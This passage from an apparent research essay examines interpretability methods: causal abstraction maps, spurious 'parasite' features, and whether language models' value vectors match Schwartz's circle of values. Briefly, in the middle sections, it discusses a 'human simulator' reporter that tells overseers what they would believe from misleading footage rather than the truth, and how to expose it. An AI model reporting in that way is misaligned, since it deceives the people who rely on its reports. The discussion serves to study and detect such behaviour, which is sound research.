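The obvious remedy is to forbid complicated maps. An alignment map that can only rotate the activations can't contain a table of answers. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation is enough to reveal the equality algorithm in a network trained on the shape-pair task. They also report that researchers have often used linear methods to find variables for sentiment, arithmetic and grammar in language models.

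This restriction assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and some don't. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols use "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its size gives the symbol's position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, but a method that looks only for linear ones would probably miss one. The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that linear maps may miss real concepts, non-linear maps may find concepts that aren't there, and we have no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between.

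Linear maps can also find concepts that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Let g be this neuron's value, −3 for a man and 3 for a woman. Let n be the value along the direction that controls the verb, negative for singular and positive for plural. For a sentence about one man, (g, n) might be (−3, −1), and for one woman, (3, −1).

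We now turn the axes by 45 degrees and use the coordinates u = g + n and w = g − n. The man's sentence has u = −4 and w = −2, and the woman's has u = 2. Copying the woman's u into the man's sentence gives u = 2 and w = −2. In the original coordinates, this is g = 0 and n = 2, so the verb becomes plural. The swap makes it look as if the subject's sex determines whether the verb is plural, although the added neuron does nothing in the model.

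*Parasite Features* proves that invertible linear maps can always create such a link if the network separates the inputs clearly enough along one direction and another direction controls the output. Rotations can also do this under stricter conditions. The researchers found such links in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In Pythia 1B, they could make verbs plural by swapping in the state from a sentence about a woman.

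A more plausible example came from Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1% of the time. Researchers had suggested it might have a variable for carrying the one. Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of the model's state that behaved like this variable under swaps. But when they removed it, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with about 99.1% when they removed random parts of the same size. The model therefore seems to rely very little on this part, although language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

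### New cases and actual use

Another remedy is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, swap accuracy was low because the map had memorised facts about particular names. Geiger and colleagues argue that such tests matter because we want explanations that predict what a system will do next. If a child solves the shape-pair task by comparing two relations, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict a language model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

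Testing on new cases rules out maps that have memorised their training data. However, the false link between a subject's sex and the verb also worked on sentences that the researchers had held back from training. The human simulator passes every test that people can mark correctly from the footage, even on new cases. To expose it, we need cases where the footage is misleading but we know the truth anyway. Developers could create some by faking footage, but they would have to assume that the reporter treats those fakes like the ones they can't detect.

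A third remedy is to require that the system itself uses the state we have mapped. Geiger and colleagues adopt three criteria for saying that part of a system represents a property:

- it carries information about the property;
- the system uses that information to perform the task;
- it can misrepresent the property.

The use criterion rules out the inert neuron and counts against the carrying variable in Llama. Both passed the swap test, so a successful swap isn't enough to establish use. We also need to know what happens in normal operation. Removing the state gives evidence about this, assuming the rest of the network doesn't compensate for the loss.

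Checking which information the system uses can rule out some translations, but more than one may remain. A system that predicts camera footage probably uses the diamond's real position, since that affects what the cameras show later. If it also predicts what people will do, it probably uses what they believe about the diamond too. Those beliefs nearly always match the diamond's real position, so someone looking for the system's representation of "the diamond is in the vault" could find either one.

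The misrepresentation criterion prevents us from making a map correct by definition. Suppose a network treats one pair of different shapes as the same and gives the wrong answer. We could describe this as a mistake about sameness, or we could match the state to "the same, or this particular pair" and find no mistake. The second map fits the network better, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first may still explain more, for example because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error. If we are looking for "wellbeing" in an AI system, the map that best fits its behaviour might also build the system's mistakes about wellbeing into the concept.

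Even the strangest unrestricted alignment map lets us control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, so Geiger and colleagues accept that the network carries out the algorithm in a minimal sense. They ask for more only when we want to explain or predict. That position makes sense for a general theory of computation, but it is less useful to someone who wants to read a system's state to find out whether a patient is well, because when the map contains the whole algorithm, the answer may come from the map rather than the system.

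### What a uniqueness theorem for values would have to state

A recent theorem has nearly the right form. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) considers networks that store each concept in a block of several coordinates, and proves exactly which changes of coordinates preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks. We can rewrite the coordinates within each block in any invertible way and then rearrange them, as long as we keep track of which ones belong to which concept. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction.

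For example, suppose x₁ records whether an answer is honest and x₂ whether it is kind, each as 0 or 1. We can replace x₁ with y₁, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree, and keep y₂ = x₂, without losing any information. But to set honesty to 0, we must now copy y₂ into y₁, whatever its value, so the intervention no longer sets a coordinate to a fixed value. By the theorem, interventions on whole blocks are meaningful in the measurement theorist's sense, but the individual coordinates inside a block are not.

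But Zaghw and colleagues assume that we already know which block goes with which concept. If we don't know which block represents kindness and which represents power, we face the same ambiguity as with the half-turn of the circle. Natural latents have the same limitation, since Wentworth and Lorell's theorem determines them only up to their labels.

For value concepts, we need a theorem about what a person would care about under each of the remaining maps. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be two maps from the machine's states to the states a person distinguishes, and let U be the person's utility function, with its zero and unit fixed. The theorem might say that if both maps belong to an admissible class M, preserve the relations R to within an error ε, and agree with the labels L, then

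|U(φ₁(s)) − U(φ₂(s))| ≤ δ for every state s in a domain D,

where δ shrinks to zero as ε does.

Each part of this statement addresses a difficulty. The class M must exclude maps that contain the answers, and we need a reason to believe that the right map belongs to it. We must fix the relations R in the network before looking for the map, or Newman's objection applies. The labels L must include enough cases to break the symmetries, and some cases where appearances mislead, or the direct translator and the human simulator will both satisfy the conditions. The bound δ matters because measurements are never exact. On the slightly uneven circle, exact distances would pick out one map, but with a small error allowed, the half-turn also fits, and δ is then as large as the difference between kindness and power.

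The theorem doesn't have to single out one map, since maps that differ only in ways the person doesn't care about give the same U. The domain D is probably the hardest part to get right. It should include the faked footage, where we most need the answer and can't check it. It should leave out the mirrored dog until someone decides what "healthy" means there, since until then U has no settled value for the two maps to agree on.

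## Do the internals of current language models preserve the structure of human values?

With an unrestricted map, researchers can find almost any structure in almost any network. Those who study values in language models mostly avoid this problem by fixing the map in advance. They use the same method to turn each value into a vector, then check whether the relations among the vectors match those among human values.

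The relation they check is usually similarity. Let (a, b) ≽ (c, d) mean that people judge a and b at least as alike as c and d, and let s be the similarity of two vectors. The recipe gives a faithful map if

(a, b) ≽ (c, d) if and only if s(a, b) ≥ s(c, d).

If people find kindness and loyalty more alike than kindness and power, then in a faithful map the vectors for kindness and loyalty must be closer together than those for kindness and power. The usual choice for s is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Twenty values form 190 pairs, so a faithful map has to get 17,955 comparisons between pairs right.

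### Similarity as distance

A spatial representation of similarity treats unlike things as far apart. A distance d has to satisfy three conditions:

- minimality: d(a, a) = 0, and no distance is negative;
- symmetry: d(a, b) = d(b, a);
- the triangle inequality: d(a, b) + d(b, c) ≥ d(a, c).

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned all three metric axioms. Minimality implies that all objects are equally similar to themselves, but in some recognition experiments people identify an object as a different object more often than as itself. The triangle inequality implies that if a is very close to b, and b is very close to c, then a can't be far from c. In Tversky's example, Jamaica resembled Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba resembled Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia hardly resembled each other.

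Tversky points out that such examples don't refute the triangle inequality, because a ranking of distances contains no information about their sums. If we give the two similar pairs a distance of 1 and the dissimilar pair a distance of 2, the inequality holds. We can represent any ranking of distances with values from 1 to 2 in the same way.

The same construction works for cosines. For twenty values, we can choose 190 pairwise cosines, ranked in any order we like, as long as each is smaller than 1/19 in absolute value. A standard result about matrices guarantees that twenty vectors with those cosines exist. So if people rank the pairs consistently and symmetrically, some set of vectors is faithful to their ranking. We can still test whether the vectors that a given method extracts from a given model are faithful.

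Symmetry is a stronger restriction because ordinal data can refute it. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea, and an ellipse to be more similar to a circle than a circle is to an ellipse. No distance or cosine can reproduce these judgments, because both are the same in either direction.

Tversky therefore replaced distance with a comparison of features. If A and B are the sets of features of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

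S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A).

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. The first term covers the features a and b share, the second those only a has, and the third those only b has. Suppose the features shared by North Korea and China have a prominence of 5, North Korea's unique features 2, and China's unique features 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 1 − 1.5 = 2.5, and that of China to North Korea is 5 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.5. If similarity judgments meet the conditions of a representation theorem, such an f and S exist, and both are interval scales.

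Asymmetric similarity measures exist for neural networks. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) turns Tversky's formula into a component that a network can learn. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) measures how often a classifier confuses one word with another, which can differ from the rate of the reverse mistake. Studies of values in language models still mostly use cosine similarity, which is symmetric.

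### How round is the circle of values?

We also need to say which human structure the vectors should match. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values is more explicit. It arranges values in a circle according to the motives behind them.

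The evidence for the circle comes from questionnaires about what matters to people. Researchers correlate the answers and use multidimensional scaling to plot the values on a plane, with positively correlated values close together and negatively correlated ones far apart. The circle therefore shows which values the same people tend to prioritize, which may differ from which values people would call similar. Someone might find wealth and charity alike because both involve money, although people who care most about one may care less about the other.

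According to *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), the circular structure of values has broad support across cultures. That evidence supports the order of the values, but not exact angles between them. Schwartz's 1992 version had ten values, and the refined version has 19. Researchers in language processing often use 20, adding "universalism: objectivity", the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view. If we space the values evenly, universalism takes up one-tenth of the circle in the ten-value version and one-fifth in the 20-value version, where four of the values are kinds of universalism. The angles therefore depend partly on how finely psychologists have divided each value.

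### Looking for the circle in a language model

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. Its dataset has 26,428 items, each with a question, one of 20 values, an answer that expresses the value and an answer that is neutral about it. About 97% of the items come from an existing collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its supporting premise as the answer that expresses the value. A language model wrote the neutral answers. In a manual check of 100 items, 89 were valid.

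The vector for a value was extracted from 90% of a sample of 200 items. The simplest method, contrastive activation addition, runs the model on both answers to each question, records its internal activations at one layer, and averages the differences. Adding the resulting vector to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, should make the model favour answers that express the value. Sparse activation steering does something similar with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Other methods search for a vector that changes the model's output as desired, without taking into account where the activations lie.

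The comparison with the circle has four steps.

1. Subtract the average of the 20 vectors from each of them, and scale the results to length 1.
2. Compute the cosine for each of the 190 pairs.
3. Compute the cosine that the theory predicts. On an evenly spaced circle, two values k steps apart should have a cosine of cos(18° × k).
4. Rank the pairs by each set of cosines and correlate the rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

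The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. Its base version has learned only to predict text, while its instruction-tuned version has also learned to follow requests. The last column shows how much more often the base model chose answers that express the value with steering than without it.

| Recipe | Source of the vector | Correlation, base | Correlation, tuned | Steering gain, base (points) |
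| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse activation steering | activations | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Contrastive activation addition | activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | activations | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | activations | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| Raw activations, no steering | activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| BiPO | desired output | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | desired output | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
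| COLD-Steer | desired output | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

OPT steered the model almost as well as sparse activation steering, but the arrangement of its vectors hardly resembled the circle. Many directions can push a model towards the same answer, so a method based only on the answer won't necessarily find the one the model uses for the value.

The match improved with model size within each family. For contrastive activation addition, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models tested, and from 0.13 to 0.41 between Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the trend continues in the much larger commercial systems. Abootorabi and colleagues report two correlations for this method on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.50 and 0.37, so small differences probably don't mean much.

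### How far is 0.51 from a faithful map?

A correlation of 0.51 means that the theory accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranking. The theory predicts which pair is more alike in 16,200 of the 17,955 comparisons, those between pairs at different distances on an evenly spaced circle. If the two sets of cosines are roughly jointly normal, a rank correlation of 0.51 implies that the model's ordering matches the theory's in about 68% of these comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure is about 61% for the tuned model, 57% for raw activations and 54% for OPT.

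A faithful map would order 100% of these comparisons correctly, but at 68%, more than 5,000 are wrong. The remaining 1,755 comparisons are between pairs at equal distances, which a faithful map would have to reproduce as exact ties. The vectors therefore preserve some of the circle's structure, but the mapping is far from a homomorphism.

Some of the shortfall may be due to the circle rather than the model. Abootorabi and colleagues acknowledge that the circle is an idealisation, which even human questionnaire data fit only approximately. To find out how much of the shortfall is due to the model, we would need to compare people's answers with the same evenly spaced circle.

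Some of the match may also come from the way arguments were labelled. Crowdworkers could attach several values to one argument, so an argument for a public hospital might be labelled with both caring and the security of society. If annotators often give two neighbouring values to the same argument, the vectors for those values will be similar whatever the model has learned. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on a sample in which about half the items had a single label. The correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for sparse activation steering and from 0.22 to 0.12 for raw activations. They attribute part of the drop to the change of sample, which is reasonable, but multiple labels may well explain the rest. Paraphrasing every question and answer made less difference (the correlation was 0.44), so the match doesn't depend mainly on particular wordings.

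The correlation of 0.51 has a p-value below 10⁻¹³, but that calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent observations. Each vector appears in 19 pairs, so one unusual vector can shift many cosines. Shuffling the names of the values among the vectors would be a fairer test. The highest correlations would probably remain significant, but the 0.22 for raw activations might not.

Other studies find the circle in a coarser form. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, extracted directions for Schwartz's original ten values and kept the component shared between expressing a value unprompted and expressing it when prompted to. Projected onto a plane, these components matched the theory's four broad groups of values with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. If the fit may rotate, reflect and rescale the four points, that is not far above chance, because four random points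 would then match a square with an average R² of about 0.5. A more informative result is that the arrangement of all ten values matched the theory better than random arrangements did.

*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a network trained to check whether behaviour fits a value scored 0.75 out of 1 for circular order, although the network may confuse achievement with self-direction. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) finds that embeddings of questionnaire items recover Schwartz's dimensions about as well as human answers to them do. This suggests that much of the structure is in how people write about values.

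### Predicting the side effects of training

The circle is a theory about people, but we can also ask whether the similarities among a model's value vectors predict anything about the model. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how the models' adherence to other values changed.

They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its model Claude should behave. For 49 of these values, they trained four open base models, once on human preference data and once on synthetic examples. They then tested the trained models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. The effect of training on value v on another value w is the change in how often the model sides with w, divided by the largest possible change in that direction. For example,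 if a model sided with w in 60% of scenarios before training on v and in 80% afterwards, it closed half of the gap to 100%, so the effect is 0.5. If the rate fell from 60% to 30%, it dropped half of the way to zero, so the effect is −0.5.

Similarity between written descriptions of the values hardly predicted these effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best activation-based method reached 0.45, which would put two effects in the right order about 65% of the time. This method used only the base model and some generic examples of answers for and against each value, so developers could apply it before any training.

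These effects can also be asymmetric, as Tversky found for similarity. Training on v may promote w more than training on w promotes v, and a cosine can't represent the difference. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues averaged the effects in the two directions and correlated the result with the original effects. The correlation was 0.89, which they treat as the ceiling for any symmetric measure. So the cosine's symmetry explains only a small part of the shortfall.

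Liu and colleagues also trained 64 models, each on a different set of six values, and then inserted a response that violated those values into the conversation. Models returned to their values more often when the vectors for those values were more similar, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation with similarity between the values' descriptions was only 0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

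### A causal graph of values

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, studied which values change when another value does. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, a questionnaire about 17 values. They varied the models' answers by assigning 100 roles, such as an energy manager with a certain personality type, and by amplifying 25 features of a sparse autoencoder. They then used an algorithm to infer a causal graph for each model from the 2,525 resulting sets of answers. Each arrow in a graph runs from one value to another that it influences.

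They compared each graph with a reference graph meant to represent human understanding of values. Using new roles and questions, they steered one value and recorded how often the values downstream of it changed and how often the others did.

| Model and method of steering | Model's graph: downstream | Model's graph: others | Reference graph: downstream | Reference graph: others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
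| Gemma, roles | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama, roles | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama, features | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The models' own graphs predicted side effects better, though in three of the four cases a downstream value was only slightly more likely to change than any other. The reference graph did worse than no graph, because the values it placed downstream changed less often than the rest.

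Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures differ significantly from those of humans, but no human data went into the reference graph. GPT-4o wrote it when prompted for causal links based on Schwartz's theory and common sense. Schwartz's theory describes which values are compatible, not which cause which, and some of the 17 values, such as "anxiety disorder" and "social cynicism", aren't part of it. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o's guesses about values don't describe these two models, but it doesn't show whether people's values influence one another as the models' do.

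### Are models converging on the same concepts?

If different models arrive at the same concepts, those concepts may reflect the world, or human thought, more than the details of any one network. Natural latents would give a theoretical reason to expect models to converge in this way. Huh and colleagues proposed the best-known empirical version, the Platonic representation hypothesis, in 2024. They argued that as models become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even across different kinds of data such as text and images.

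*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models are converging to. Some of the most direct evidence for values comes from Liu and colleagues, who computed the similarity of every pair of the 66 values in eight versions of their models. These similarities had an average rank correlation of 0.84 between versions.

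The evidence looks stronger on some measures than on others. Neighbour overlap measures how often the few items closest to a given item are the same in two models. Global measures compare the whole pattern of similarities. Both can rise by chance as models grow, so Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the pairing of items between models to estimate the scores that chance alone would produce. After they corrected for this, neighbour overlap still increased with model size, but the trend in global similarity largely disappeared. The distances to the neighbours also didn't match between models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

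In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) agree that neighbour overlap is a weak criterion, but they dispute the negative result. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the highest score. Shi and colleagues show that correcting this maximum for chance can itself remove the global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question.

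Matching neighbours would not be enough to show that two models represent values in the same way. Both may place loyalty close to kindness and wealth close to power, while only one places kindness opposite power. Neighbour overlap misses this difference because it compares only nearby items, and conflicting values are far apart.

Convergence also has less interesting explanations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using a global measure on which identical representations score 1. Trained models scored 0.61 on average, but untrained models with random weights scored 0.86. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the models' shared design, and training made them less alike. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some apparent convergence may be spurious correlation, and that we should judge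 a representation by its role in the working system.

Even real convergence among models wouldn't show that they match people. Models learn from much of the same text, so they may share the same mistakes. Two models can also correlate strongly with each other but differ widely in how well they correlate with people. If two models' rankings of pairs have a correlation of 0.84 with each other, and the first has a correlation of 0.51 with people's ranking, the second model's correlation with people could be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.89.

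The most encouraging direct comparisons with people involve sensory judgments. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which GPT-4 rated the similarity of colours and of consonants. Multidimensional scaling of its ratings produced maps like those from human ratings, although the model had never seen a colour or heard a sound. Colours and sounds are easier cases than values, because people largely agree about them and a few dimensions describe them well.

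### Encoding a value and acting on it

A model encodes a value if its internal state distinguishes text that expresses the value from text that doesn't. It acts on the value if that state leads it to make choices that accord with the value. A good crime novelist has to understand cruelty but need not be cruel, and a language model that predicts human writing similarly has to represent values that it may never act on.

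Most of the evidence above concerns how models encode values, rather than whether they act on them. Like a successful swap, steering with a vector for kindness shows that the vector can influence the model's answers, but not that the model normally uses it. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that models resemble each other mainly in how they process their input, before they reach a decision, and less in how they produce an answer. Instruction tuning weakened the circle in Qwen3.5-9B, but that doesn't show that the tuned model behaves worse. To find out which values a model acts on, we have to observe its choices when values conflict, as Liu and colleagues did.

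Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, show why good encoding helps and why it isn't enough. They collected people's ratings of short descriptions of actions for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. They also asked people and several language models how similar the actions were. The study is therefore one of the few on values that compare models with human similarity judgments rather than with a theory.

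A simple learning agent then used one language model's similarity judgments to learn the human ratings. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions and received a reward based on that action's rating. Agents with more human-like similarity judgments learned the ratings faster, chose fewer harmful actions while learning and did better on actions they hadn't seen. If stealing candy earns a penalty, an agent that groups actions as people do will also avoid other kinds of theft.

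But similarity alone doesn't determine which actions are good. In the mathematical version of this experiment, the agent predicts the rating of a new action as a weighted sum of the ratings it already knows, and the weights depend only on the similarities. If we reverse the sign of every known rating, every prediction changes sign too. So if we rewarded the worst actions, an agent with perfectly human similarity judgments would learn to prefer them just as quickly as it would have learned to prefer the best ones.
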